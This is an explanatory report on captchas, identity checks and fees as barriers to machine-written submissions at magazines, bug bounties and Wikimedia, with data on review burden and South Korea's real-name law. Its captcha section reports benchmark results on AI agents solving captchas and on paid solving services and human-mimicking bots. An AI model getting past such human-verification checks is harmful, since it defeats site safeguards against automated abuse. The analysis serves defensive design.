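# Captchas, identity checks and small fees as barriers to automated submissions on open platforms

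## Why are open platforms considering barriers to submission?

An open platform accepts submissions from anyone, without requiring membership or an invitation. Examples include magazines that read unsolicited stories, public code repositories, comment sections and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce a plausible-looking submission to any of these in minutes. People still have to spend time checking each one, and some platforms now receive more than their staff or volunteers can review.

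Several remedies require senders to clear an obstacle before anybody reads their work. A captcha is a test, or a check that runs in the background, meant to let people through and stop programs. An identity check matches a person to an official document, usually with a live photograph. Platforms can also charge a submission fee or take a deposit, which they return unless they judge the submission abusive. All of these make a platform somewhat less open, so the case for them depends partly on how much openness is worth.

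Open submission has been worth a lot to curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations in *The pressure*, on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The project's security team had seven people in 2025. From April 2019 to January 2026 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid a little over $100,000 for 87 flaws that strangers reported and the team confirmed as vulnerabilities. That is roughly $1,150 per flaw, which is cheap for code that runs in phones, cars and televisions.

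Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, gets stories from writers it would never have known to invite. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions from 133 countries in 2025, about 60% of them from the United States. Although only 179 stories, or 1.2%, reached a second round of reading, Neil Clarke, the magazine's founder and editor, keeps submissions open because he wants new and lesser-known writers to have a way in.

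Even in good times, open platforms read many submissions that they reject. Clarkesworld reads about 80 stories for each one that merits a second look.

### Minutes to produce, hours to check

Open submission used to be manageable because submitting something took effort. Someone selling a story had to write it first, and someone reporting a flaw in curl had to read enough code to describe it. This effort screened out most people who weren't serious, though no platform had designed it to do so. Chatbots removed much of that effort. Prakash (2023), in *‘Out-of-hand’ flood of ChatGPT-like A.I.-generated stories*, quoted Clarke's complaint that such tools let people make quick, free content that they have no hope of selling to him.

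Reviewing submissions has not become easier at the same rate as producing them. In daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each security report occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of labor in total. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, and some of his colleagues have perhaps three hours a week for all their curl work. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he wrote that assessing a report takes from hours up to several days.

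A false security report may take one prompt to write, but it is slow to refute because it has the same form as a true one. It names a function in the program and describes how an attacker could make that function misbehave. To dismiss the report, somebody has to find the code, work out what it does with the given input, and confirm that the described failure can't happen.

The effect on reviewers depends on the confirmed rate, the share of submissions that prove valid after review. If a review takes *c* hours on average and the confirmed rate is *p*, reviewers spend *c*/*p* hours for every valid submission they find. When *p* drops from 15% to 5%, the review time per valid submission triples, even if the number of submissions stays the same, though in practice it usually rises too. Reviewers have little control over *p* because it depends on who submits and what they send.

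### Clarkesworld closes its doors

Clarkesworld had trouble early with the volume of automated submissions. The magazine normally received about 1,100 submissions a month, according to a New York Times interview quoted in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*. Its editor, Neil Clarke, typically rejected ten or so a month for plagiarism and banned the senders. He banned about 100 people in January 2023 and more than 500 in February. In mid-February, Clarke (2023) wrote in *A Concerning Trend* that 38% of that month's submissions so far had led to bans.

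On 20 February 2023, Neil Clarke closed the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* to new stories after more than 50 submissions came in before noon. He told NPR that the magazine had by then received 700 legitimate submissions and 500 machine-written ones that month (NPR Illinois, *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions*, 2023). He expected the month to end at double the usual volume.

Clarke easily recognized the machine-written stories. In the interview transcribed in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), he called them worse than nearly anything he had seen in 17 years and said he was never in danger of publishing one. But they buried the other 700 submissions. He blamed "side hustle" promoters, who told their followers that ChatGPT could earn them quick money and circulated lists of paying magazines. Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word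 and is normally open all year, and other editors told Clarke that well-paid, always-open magazines were being hit hardest.

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with an automatic check that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, but machine-written stories kept arriving. Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024) put them at about half of the magazine's 1,500 to 2,500 monthly submissions. Sheila Williams, the editor of Asimov's Science Fiction, reported in Locus' *Year-in-Review* (2024) that at least 294 of the 1,149 stories her magazine received in December 2023 were AI-generated.

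Submissions have since become harder to sort. Excluding those that led to bans, Clarkesworld received roughly 130 more stories a month in 2025 than in 2024. The number that Clarke thought were probably "assisted" or translated by AI, though he wasn't sure, also rose by roughly 130 a month, so these stories apparently account for all of the growth.

### curl's falling confirmed rate

curl received far fewer submissions, but each took far more work to handle. daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) covers the 477 reports made to the bounty up to October 2024, about six a month. The team confirmed 15.4% of them as vulnerabilities, while 19.4% described real bugs that didn't affect security and 65.3% described no bug at all. In 2025 the confirmed rate fell below 5%, while reports rose from about two a week in the first half of the year to three or four a week by September. Stenberg ended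 the bounty on 31 January 2026.

Most of the drop came from reports that weren't obviously machine-made. Stenberg classed about 20% of the submissions in the first half of 2025 as "AI slop", meaning reports that were obviously machine-made and worthless. Without them, the confirmed rate would rise only from 5% to about 6%, still far short of 15%. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled many of the other reporters but left less obvious traces. This seems likely, particularly for me-too reports, but is hard to verify. He also allows that earlier researchers may already have found the easy flaws.

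curl was also unusual. HackerOne, the company that hosts its security reports, compared it with other open-source projects that pay bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report volumes stayed mostly flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg thinks the prospect of money is a large part of the explanation, but the other projects paid too, so money can't be all of it.

### Automated and worthless are different properties

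An automated submission is one that a program produced or sent, with little or no human work on it. Such submissions can be useful, and the curl project now has good evidence of this. By the first half of 2026, the project was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and their quality was far higher than before. In November it joined a program in which the AI company Anthropic scans important open-source software, and received 45 findings in one batch. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, counted five of them as confirmed vulnerabilities so far and almost all the rest as genuine bugs. Under the old bounty, when reporters were mostly human, about two-thirds of reports described no bug at all.

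A filter that perfectly separated people from programs would have blocked that batch but let through what Stenberg calls "human slop", useless reports with no visible sign of AI.

Fiction magazines are in a different position because many of them care about a story's origin for its own sake. Clarkesworld refuses any story written, developed or translated with AI tools, however good it is. In 2023 this hardly mattered, because editors could recognize machine-written stories by their bad writing. It matters now because editors can miss them. Lesley Conner, the editor of Apex Magazine, wrote in its October 2026 article *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that AI stories had recently got past several publishers and that Apex had printed one.

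Good automated work can also overwhelm a platform, and a barrier that removes only nonsense would not solve that. In October 2026 curl was receiving about ten reports a day for a stretch, by the count in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project decided to send low- and medium-severity reports straight to its public bug tracker, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described the key maintainers as strained and overloaded and called the change part of a survival strategy.

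### What each barrier checks

A captcha checks that a person is present, an identity check establishes who that person is, and a fee or deposit shows that the sender will risk money on the submission. None of these examines the work itself. Each is a proxy for what the platform wants to know, and how well it filters depends on how closely the two are related.

Clarke told the New York Times that the people who flooded Clarkesworld were "prompting, dumping, pasting and submitting". Since a person was at the keyboard, a captcha would have let most of them through. An identity check would have made his bans effective, but he rejected the available services because they don't work in every country. A fee would have targeted the motive, since somebody hoping for easy money from a story that has no chance would lose a little on every attempt. Clarke thought a fee would drive away too many legitimate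 authors, and for similar reasons Stenberg has so far declined to charge curl's reporters.

Their objections concern false rejection, in which a filter turns away a legitimate submitter or submission. The other error a filter can make is letting bad work in.

Making a filter stricter generally lets fewer machine-written submissions through but rejects more human ones. Suppose Clarkesworld had run its 700 human and 500 machine-written stories through a hypothetical detector that caught 90% of the machine-written stories and wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones. It would have let through 50 machine-written stories and turned away 35 human writers. A stricter setting that caught 98% and wrongly flagged 15% would have let through only 10 machine-written stories but turned away 105 writers.

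How much each error matters varies by platform. If curl turns away a true report, a security hole may stay open on a very large number of devices, whereas letting in a false one takes up an afternoon for several people. Accepting bad work can also lead a platform to reject good work later. After the story that Apex printed, Conner wrote that she felt she had to treat every author as a suspect.

Clarke softens the trade-off by reading the suspicious queue himself and banning a sender only when he is certain. He returns misfiled stories to the main queue and has published some of them. A wrongly flagged story is delayed by anything from a few hours to a couple of weeks. He can correct these mistakes because the magazine already has the story. If a writer sees a fee or a passport request and gives up, the magazine has no story to recover and never learns that the writer existed, so false rejections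 by a barrier are much harder to count than a detector's mistakes.

### Once per account or at every submission

A platform can impose a barrier once, when someone opens an account, or each time that person submits something. If the barrier requires *b* in time or money and the account makes *n* submissions, the average per submission is *b*/*n* in the first case and *b* in the second.

An identity check places a greater burden per story on the newcomers whom open platforms exist to reach than on mass senders. If the check takes ten minutes, a first-time author with one story spends ten minutes on it, while someone who sends 200 generated stories from the same account spends three seconds per story.

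Bans are supposed to correct this by limiting *n*, but they work only if the next account is hard to get, and often it isn't. On HackerOne, reporters lose reputation when a project closes their reports as not applicable, but new users can open another account the following week, and Stenberg called banning them a "rather toothless threat". The obvious way around a per-account barrier is a Sybil attack, in which one person or program poses as many separate users, so the barrier's strength depends on how hard it is to get another account.

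Spreading submissions across many accounts doesn't get around a per-submission barrier. A hundred reports face it a hundred times whether they come from one account or a hundred, so the platform doesn't need to know who is behind them. But good contributors also face it every time, including a researcher who has already sent twenty valid reports, unless the platform exempts them or, in the case of a fee, refunds it.

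Platforms can require a captcha or payment at sign-up or with each submission. Identity checks nearly always happen once, because few people would photograph their passport for every story or bug report. How well these checks limit mass submissions therefore depends on how hard it is to get a second identity.

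## Can a captcha still tell a person from a program?

Captcha is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the early 2000s. A website gives each visitor a task that is easy for people and hard for programs, and admits whoever solves it. A program sets the task and marks the answer, so the staff time needed for testing doesn't grow with the number of visitors.

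Marking answers is harder with photographs than with distorted text. A program that distorts text already has the answer, because it starts with a word and warps the picture of it. It has no such answer for a photograph. *Fix Wikimedia captchas*, a page dating mostly from about 2020 on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, includes a description by the foundation's developers of the usual solution. The service asks two questions and already has the answer to one. If the visitor gets that one right, the service treats the other answer as right too and uses it to mark later visitors.

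### From distorted text to hidden scores

In the earliest captchas, people had to type out distorted letters. As programs got better at reading them, designers distorted the letters further, and people began to fail too. By 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Services moved on to photographs, asking visitors to pick out the squares that contained a car or a traffic light, and then to small games such as turning an animal the right way up or sliding a puzzle piece into its gap.

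Google advertised that it used people's captcha answers to label images and build machine-learning datasets. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the web standards body W3C, raises the possibility that solved captchas help train the programs that defeat later ones.

Many captchas are now background checks, and visitors see a puzzle only if the check leaves doubt. In the checkbox version of Google's reCAPTCHA, the visitor ticks a box, and Google adds an image task if the visitor's cookies don't provide enough information (*Dazed & Confused*, 2023). In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) found evidence that reCAPTCHA relies heavily on cookies and browsing history. Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, has the visitor's browser do a small computation, checks it for the features and quirks of real browsers, and looks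 for signs of human behavior. It also compares the visitor with people who passed a captcha earlier.

A hidden score estimates how closely a visitor resembles earlier visitors who were probably people. Scoring services keep their rules secret because anyone who knew the rules could imitate the right signals. Outsiders can therefore test puzzles much more thoroughly than scores, and most of the published evidence is about puzzles.

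### Letting the device maker vouch

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with a statement from the maker of the visitor's phone or computer that the device is genuine. The device holds a secret key in a chip, where its owner can't read it. When a website asks for proof, the device uses the key to prove to its maker that it is genuine, and gets a signed token in return. The website checks the signature and admits the visitor, who may notice nothing. hCaptcha, one of the main captcha companies, dates Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, to June 2022 in its blog index, *Attack Prevention*.

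Some designs use cryptography to separate issuing a token from using it, so the maker doesn't learn which site the visitor went to and the site doesn't learn whose device it was. Wikimedia's developers thought the Trust Token API, a Google proposal of this kind, was promising in the long term, but too few browsers and captcha services supported it.

A token shows that a genuine device sent the request, but software can operate a genuine phone, so the token doesn't show that a person was using it. Attestation does make large numbers of submissions expensive. If a service issues each device at most *t* tokens a day, somebody who wants *N* submissions a day needs *N*/*t* devices. This would hinder a spammer who wants to open 10,000 accounts, but not somebody who sends three worthless bug reports a week from his own laptop.

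It also leaves out people whose devices are too old or come from a maker that doesn't take part. A site that wants to admit them has to keep another way in, and automated senders will use it. Wikimedia's developers made the same point about optional captcha services, which can help disabled users but can't make a site more secure.

### Success rates of people and programs

Searles and colleagues chose ten kinds of captcha based on a survey of the 200 most popular websites, and paid 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk job marketplace to solve one of each. They compared people's speed and accuracy with those of the fastest published attacks.

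| Captcha | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |

Programs were more accurate than people wherever figures exist for both. The figures for distorted text probably understate people's accuracy, though, because the researchers used agreement between participants as a stand-in for it. Ignoring differences in capitalization raised average agreement from 65% to 85%. The program figures come from other researchers, each of whom attacked one kind of captcha under conditions they chose themselves.

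A year later, Plesner and colleagues used a program to solve 100% of reCAPTCHA v2's image captchas, up from 68–71% in earlier attacks. They also found no significant difference in how many challenges people and the program had to solve to pass.

Those programs were specialized, so a website could set attackers back by switching to another kind of puzzle. Switching helps less against general AI agents, which operate a web browser much as a person would. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested people and agents on 20 kinds of modern captcha. People solved 93.3%, and every agent fell far short. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026), by much the same team, reported that the gap had closed on several of these puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed an animal-selection puzzle every time and a harder puzzle called Bingo 80–90% of the time.

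The team responded by designing 27 new kinds of puzzle. Some reveal their answer only through motion, and others require a precise drag or keeping count over several steps. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average, while the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. The other five models solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. Giving Gemini 3 Flash more time to reason raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

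Part of this gap comes from how the team chose the puzzles. They kept a new kind only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%, so the models were tested on puzzles that a similar model had mostly failed. Models had already begun to solve one kind, the still jigsaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60% of them but failed nearly everything else.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of captcha, using pages built for the purpose. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the three weakest models passed between 9% and 20% of the time. Four of the eight transcribed distorted text without error. Opus 4.6's pass rate fell to 79% when distracting content surrounded the captcha, and to 62% with harder versions of five of the puzzles.

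The researchers also tested versions that accepted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle should be solved. Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight kinds of puzzle, and the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. This supports the captcha companies' move toward watching behavior, although the researchers used their own checks, which were much simpler than a commercial service's.

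Even a 45% pass rate for agents leaves a website with little protection if it allows retries. An agent that passes each attempt independently with probability *p* gets through at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over three attempts, that is 83% for an agent with a 45% pass rate and 17% for one with a 5.9% pass rate. Allowing only one attempt would help, but people in Searles's study failed roughly a fifth of image captchas, so the site would turn away about a fifth of its legitimate visitors.

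Stronger models have come out since both of the 2026 tests, so the success rates in those tests probably understate what current agents can do. Designers can still find puzzles that agents fail and people pass, but they now have to replace those puzzles within months, whereas distorted text lasted for about a decade.

### A thousand solves for a dollar

If people can solve a captcha, they can be paid to solve it. Solving services forward each puzzle to a worker, often in a low-wage country, and return the answer within seconds. Motoyama and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought solves from these services and signed up as workers. The cheapest services charged about $1 per thousand captchas, and workers could earn as little as $0.50 per thousand. A decade later, Wikimedia's developers put the usual price at around the same $1 per thousand.

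When senders can buy captcha solutions cheaply, a captcha works as a very small submission fee, except that the money goes to the solving service. If solves cost *P* dollars per thousand, each submission costs the sender an extra *P*/1000 dollars. A sender who has probability *p* of earning *V* dollars from a submission will keep submitting as long as *pV* is greater than *P*/1000.

Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story earns $600. If solving a captcha costs a tenth of a cent, the price would deter only senders who put their chance of a sale below 1 in 600,000. Solving captchas for all 500 machine-written stories the magazine received in February 2023 would have cost 50 cents in total. At ten times the price, the total would have been $5, still too little to deter the senders.

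Link spam is different because each link is worth very little. A spammer who earns a twentieth of a cent per link loses money if every post requires a captcha solved at a tenth of a cent. Wikimedia's developers used this reasoning when they proposed making captchas costlier to break and removing spam faster, so that each post would earn less and spamming would eventually become unprofitable.

Better puzzles can't raise an attacker's costs much, because the attacker can hire people to solve them. The new puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed take people 31 seconds each, so a thousand take about 8.6 hours. At $2 an hour, that labor costs about $17, or 1.7 cents per puzzle. Agents cost far more. Gemini 3 Flash's run over the 519 test puzzles cost $6.50, or roughly 40 cents per puzzle solved. GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% of the puzzles at a cost of about $3,100.

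Some services replace the puzzle with a calculation that the visitor's computer does, a method called proof of work. Visitors don't need to be able to see or know English. But commenters on Wikimedia's page cited estimates that the calculation might have to run for up to a minute before it cost an attacker more than paying for a solved captcha, while someone with a password manager can log in within half a second.

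### What legitimate users pay

Cloudflare has estimated that a captcha takes a person 32 seconds on average, a figure that W3C repeats. At $15 an hour, that time is worth about 13 cents, or 130 times what a spammer pays to have one solved. The estimate is probably high for simple captchas, since the median participant in Searles's study completed the checkbox in 3.7 seconds. Participants took 27% longer on average to solve a captcha while creating an account than when they were simply asked to solve one, and about 0.09 seconds longer for each year of age.

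In a follow-up by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 people who started a task involving captchas quit before the end. Those who met the captchas while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those asked directly to solve them. Every group saw captchas, so the study can't show how many would have quit without them. Doubling the pay halved the quitting rate in the account-creation group, but most open platforms don't pay people to submit.

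Many disabled people can't solve captchas. Blind people's screen readers can't process a picture of distorted text, and a text description would also give programs the answer. Dyslexic people and people with some cognitive disabilities often can't read the distorted text either. Audio versions exclude deaf people and rarely come in languages other than English. They can also be hard to understand, and W3C cites an early test in which four people with good hearing couldn't understand Hotmail's. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither version. W3C's accessibility guidelines permit captchas if a site offers versions for different senses, but the New Zealand Government advises its agencies to avoid them where possible.

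Accessible versions tend to be the easiest for programs. Researchers at the University of Maryland solved Google's audio captcha 90% of the time with Google's own speech recognition. hCaptcha offers written questions in place of images. In October 2025, a tester on Wikimedia Phabricator's *hCaptcha* page reported one that asked for a single number and then asked, "What is trinitrotoluene written backwards?" Wikimedia has since closed the report as resolved. But chatbots handle short written questions well, and a site that drops them for that reason shuts out the people who needed them.

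Wikipedia's old captcha also required people to read distorted English words, and the foundation's developers estimated that people failed it 20–30% of the time. They had no good data on people who don't use the Latin alphabet but thought the number affected was probably large, since billions of people speak Asian languages and most of those languages use other scripts.

W3C welcomes hidden scoring because it spares most people all of this. The remaining challenges fall on people whose browser or connection looks unusual. A Wired reporter wrote in 2025 that he rarely saw captchas any more, and Pixel Envy's *The CAPTCHA Is Changing and, for Many, Increasingly Invisible* replied that this is true only for people who don't take steps to limit tracking. Wikimedia's staff understand that visitors who use Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, are much more likely to get a puzzle. Captchas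 may also fail to load on old devices. In April 2026, an open report on Wikimedia Phabricator said that hCaptcha didn't load on iOS 12, so people with older iPhones could neither create an account nor edit a page's source text on the mobile site.

Shared networks cause a similar problem. A service that scores visitors by internet address treats everyone behind one address alike, so one spammer on a VPN or in a student dormitory can bring extra challenges to the others. Mobile carriers often put many customers behind a single address, especially in countries that received few addresses in the internet's early years. Even a well-behaved writer in one of those countries probably meets more captchas than someone with a home connection in the United States. Cloudflare now gives each visitor's browser a short-lived label that doesn't depend on the address. It introduced these labels to catch attackers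 who switch addresses, but they should also make it easier to block one bad visitor without affecting others at the same address.

The scores also reduce people's privacy, since they depend on personal data. On Wikimedia Phabricator, commenters asked the foundation to route any outside captcha through its own servers, so that the captcha company would never see users' cookies or internet addresses.

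### What captchas still stop

Captchas have survived twenty years of successful attacks because most automated senders don't bother to attack them. When Wikimedia switched off its captcha as an experiment, spam floods began at once, even though the captcha was the old distorted-text kind, which off-the-shelf text-recognition software could read a third of the time. Its developers estimated that it kept out between 66% and 99% of spambots, a wide range because they could measure so little. Between 2,000 and 10,000 spambots still got through each month, and volunteers had to find and block them by hand.

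SANS, a security training organization, reported something similar after a few months of using captchas on its own website. Of about 300 requests, one passed. SANS counted the other 99.7% as bots, which is probably close to the truth, although some failures on its login page came from people who clicked the button before the check had finished.

Wikimedia has since replaced its old captcha with hCaptcha on several of its sites, set so that 99.9% of checks show no puzzle. It ran a controlled trial on French Wikipedia from 1 October to 16 December 2025, according to the *hCaptcha* task log on Wikimedia Phabricator. Nine in ten visitors to the sign-up page got hCaptcha and the rest got the old captcha. The foundation ran a similar test for edits on the Japanese and Chinese Wikipedias and removed it in February 2026. In June 2026, its staff were still checking on Phabricator that editing and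 account creation worked in ten-year-old browsers, which suggests they thought hCaptcha was worth keeping. A count of spam accounts in each group would be stronger evidence that it works.

More determined operators get past hidden checks. According to heise online's news report *Wikipedia*, the Wikimedia Foundation found that some of the Wikipedia traffic it had counted as human came from bots built to look like people. Those bots were reading pages rather than editing them, but some of what lets a program pass as a reader would also help it pass as a contributor.

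### A person with a chatbot

A captcha tests whether a person is at the keyboard at that moment, so it can't show whether a program wrote the submission beforehand. Someone who pastes a chatbot's security report into a form passes the captcha in perhaps half a minute. At 31 seconds each, captchas would have taken the senders of Clarkesworld's 500 machine-written stories a little over four hours in total.

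A captcha strict enough to stop every program might also turn away a blind writer who uses an AI agent to fill in the submission form, because the agent is a program.

A captcha at sign-up would not keep banned people off a platform, because they can solve another in half a minute or pay a tenth of a cent to have one solved.

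## Do identity checks keep out automated submissions?

A second official photo ID is much harder to get than a second solved captcha, so a platform that checks IDs may be able to make its bans last. Companies that pay strangers have long checked IDs before sending money. In 2026 HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounties for other companies, began checking IDs before anyone could submit a report.

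Bugcrowd began requiring identity checks in May, after seeing large numbers of poor reports from new accounts and from people who switched between accounts to get around bans. HackerOne followed between July and September. HackerOne already had to verify the people it paid, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, but the new rule also covers people it may never pay.

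### How the check works at HackerOne

According to HackerOne's help page *ID Verification*, researchers first sign HackerOne's Rules of Engagement, then consent to let Veriff, an outside identity-checking company, process their data. On Veriff's site, they photograph a physical passport, identity card, residence permit or driver's license. Veriff rejects scans, photocopies and pictures of a screen. It may also ask for a selfie with the document in the frame and tell the researcher to turn their head. The session closes after about five minutes.

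At the end, Veriff confirms only that it has collected the pictures. HackerOne emails the result, usually within 72 hours, and a later manual review can reverse it, for example if the researcher used a VPN.

An approval lasts 12 months, though HackerOne can ask anyone to repeat the check sooner. Researchers who don't renew their approval can no longer submit to programs that pay. Each person may verify only one profile, in the same name as on their tax form. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who submits a forged document or has somebody else take the check. The companies that receive the reports can't see whether a researcher has passed, and they can't waive the requirement.

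Bugcrowd also asks for a live selfie and a government document, but only once. According to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, researchers who already passed a check to collect payments don't have to repeat it.

Neither platform requires the check for vulnerability disclosure programs, which accept reports of security flaws without promising money. This reduces the harm from false rejection, because someone who finds a flaw but can't pass the check may still be able to report it, though probably without pay. Senders of worthless reports can also use these programs, but most of them want money and so have little reason to.

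### What passing the check establishes

Passing a Veriff identity check shows that someone held a document that looked genuine and, if the check included a selfie, that their face matched it. This is good evidence that a real person was behind the account, at least on the day of the check.

Showing that this person has no other account takes more work, because the platform has to compare each newcomer with everyone it has already verified. It has to match names together with dates of birth, or compare faces, because one person may have a passport and a driver's license with different numbers, and thousands of people may share a name. HackerOne says it enforces its one-profile limit automatically but doesn't explain how.

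If the comparison works, a ban can be permanent, because a banned researcher would need someone else's identity to open another account.

The identity check can't show who or what wrote a report. It takes five minutes a year, and for the rest of the year a verified researcher can have an AI agent find flaws, write the reports and send them. HackerOne accepts work that AI has drafted. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), its vice president of operations, explains that researchers are responsible for the quality of what they submit, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft. Bugcrowd uses a captcha at every submission, rather than an identity check, to try to stop software from sending reports.

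An identity check reduces automated submissions mostly through the penalties the platform imposes on people it catches. How much this helps depends on how many bad submissions each person can make before a ban. Bugcrowd bans accounts at ten invalid reports. If each report takes 1.5 to 12 hours to handle, as at curl, one verified person could use up 15 to 120 hours of labor before losing the account. Bugcrowd also limits how many reports a poorly performing account can have under review at once, which spreads those hours out.

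Permanent bans do nothing about people who send bad work only once. During its flood of submissions in February 2023, Clarkesworld issued about one ban per machine-written story, so its editor seems to have caught most senders on their first story or soon after. Lasting bans would have spared him almost nothing if the senders were 500 different people, but 450 stories if they were 50 people who each came back nine times under new names.

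### HackerOne's busiest quarter

HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026, when it introduced the identity check, than in any earlier quarter. According to Lee, the volume was 22% higher than in the second quarter and 130% higher than a year earlier. Volume in October was just below September's peak.

The check evidently didn't reduce the number of reports, but it may have slowed the growth. Nobody knows how many reports would have arrived without it, since AI tools were improving during the same months. Lee's totals also appear to cover the whole platform, including the unpaid programs that don't require the check.

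Lee adds that the signal-to-noise ratio, roughly the balance of useful to useless reports, is improving, but gives no figure. Even a large improvement couldn't be credited to the identity check alone, because HackerOne made other changes in the same quarter. It expanded its use of AI agents that automatically close clear spam and duplicates, and it added people to triage, the first sorting of reports. Some of its clients also tightened their own rules. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that its public bounty would require a minimum "signal", a score HackerOne calculates from a researcher's past reports.

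Automatic closures alone could produce the improvement if HackerOne counts only the reports that reach its clients, because closing more spam raises the ratio even when researchers send the same mixture as before. The reports themselves may also have improved, as curl's did in the first half of 2026, before HackerOne's requirement began.

HackerOne has the data for a better test, because its unpaid programs still accept reports from unverified people. It could publish the monthly confirmed rate for paid and unpaid programs from early 2026 on. Better AI tools and extra staff should have helped both groups, so if the rate rose much more in the paid programs after July, the check probably contributed. However, some people who couldn't pass the check may have moved to unpaid programs and lowered the confirmed rate there, which would make the check look more effective than it is.

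### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The aim was to curb abusive comments, whether people or software wrote them. The rule first covered portals with at least 300,000 users a day. In 2009 the government extended it to all types of site with at least 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea, which later ruled on the law. Most sites relied on credit-rating agencies, which matched a user's name to their resident registration number (a national identity number), or to a phone or credit card number. Users could still post under nicknames, but the site had to keep their details until six months after the post came down.

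Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected about two million posts from the political forum of one of the country's biggest portals and counted those that contained any of 34 swear words. The share fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law took effect to 3.7% in the 60 days after. Around the same date in 2006, with no law, it had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%, so the law may have cut swearing by about two percentage points, or more than a third. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

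The check itself may not have caused this. Most large Korean sites already asked for registration numbers at sign-up, so many of the forum's users had probably passed a check before the law existed. For them, the law may mostly have changed how likely they thought prosecution was. Swearing fell by half in the group of people who posted more than 15 times a month. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before the law, the heavy posters swore more often afterwards, and only the lightest posters swore clearly less. The heavy group's drop in swearing may have come from a change in who was posting.

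Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, found more abuse on news sites that checked commenters' identities than on sites that didn't. They compared 13,219 political comments from 26 sites in the two weeks before the April 2012 general election. By then the regulator had announced the end of the law requiring checks, and some sites had stopped. On sites that still checked, 18.1% of comments contained abuse, compared with 11.5% on the others. Only five of the 26 sites were still checking, and their readers may have been angrier to begin with.

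Cho and Kwon suspect that the check put off people who had little to gain from commenting and left the most opinionated. People who wrote ten or more comments produced 48% of the comments on the sites that checked, compared with 21% on the others. If they are right, a check could lower the confirmed rate at magazines and bug bounties by driving away people with one story to submit or one bug to report, while committed mass senders put up with it.

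Comments also became rarer, at least for a time. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* reports a clear short-term drop on the portal Daum. In Cho and Kim's study, daily posts on the forum fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, but political events pushed the number well above its old level within six months.

According to Poynter (2012), a study by the government's own regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that the law had cut malicious comments by only 0.9%. The court noted that the commission's research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.

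Meanwhile the sites had collected a great deal of personal data. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular sites, in a country of about 50 million people. AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported that the stolen data included names, email addresses and national identity numbers. The law firm blog Inside Privacy argued in *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* that the real-name law had made the breach worse, although SK Communications, which ran both sites, had reportedly encrypted some of the sensitive data. By August the government was going ahead with plans to scrap the real-name system, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011).

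The theft also undermined the check itself. Sites often needed only a name and a registration number to verify somebody, so anyone with the stolen data could pass as one of the victims. HackerOne's check is harder to cheat because it requires the physical document. But if a firm stores photographs of documents and faces, impostors could use them after a breach, and the damage would be hard to repair because people can't change their faces.

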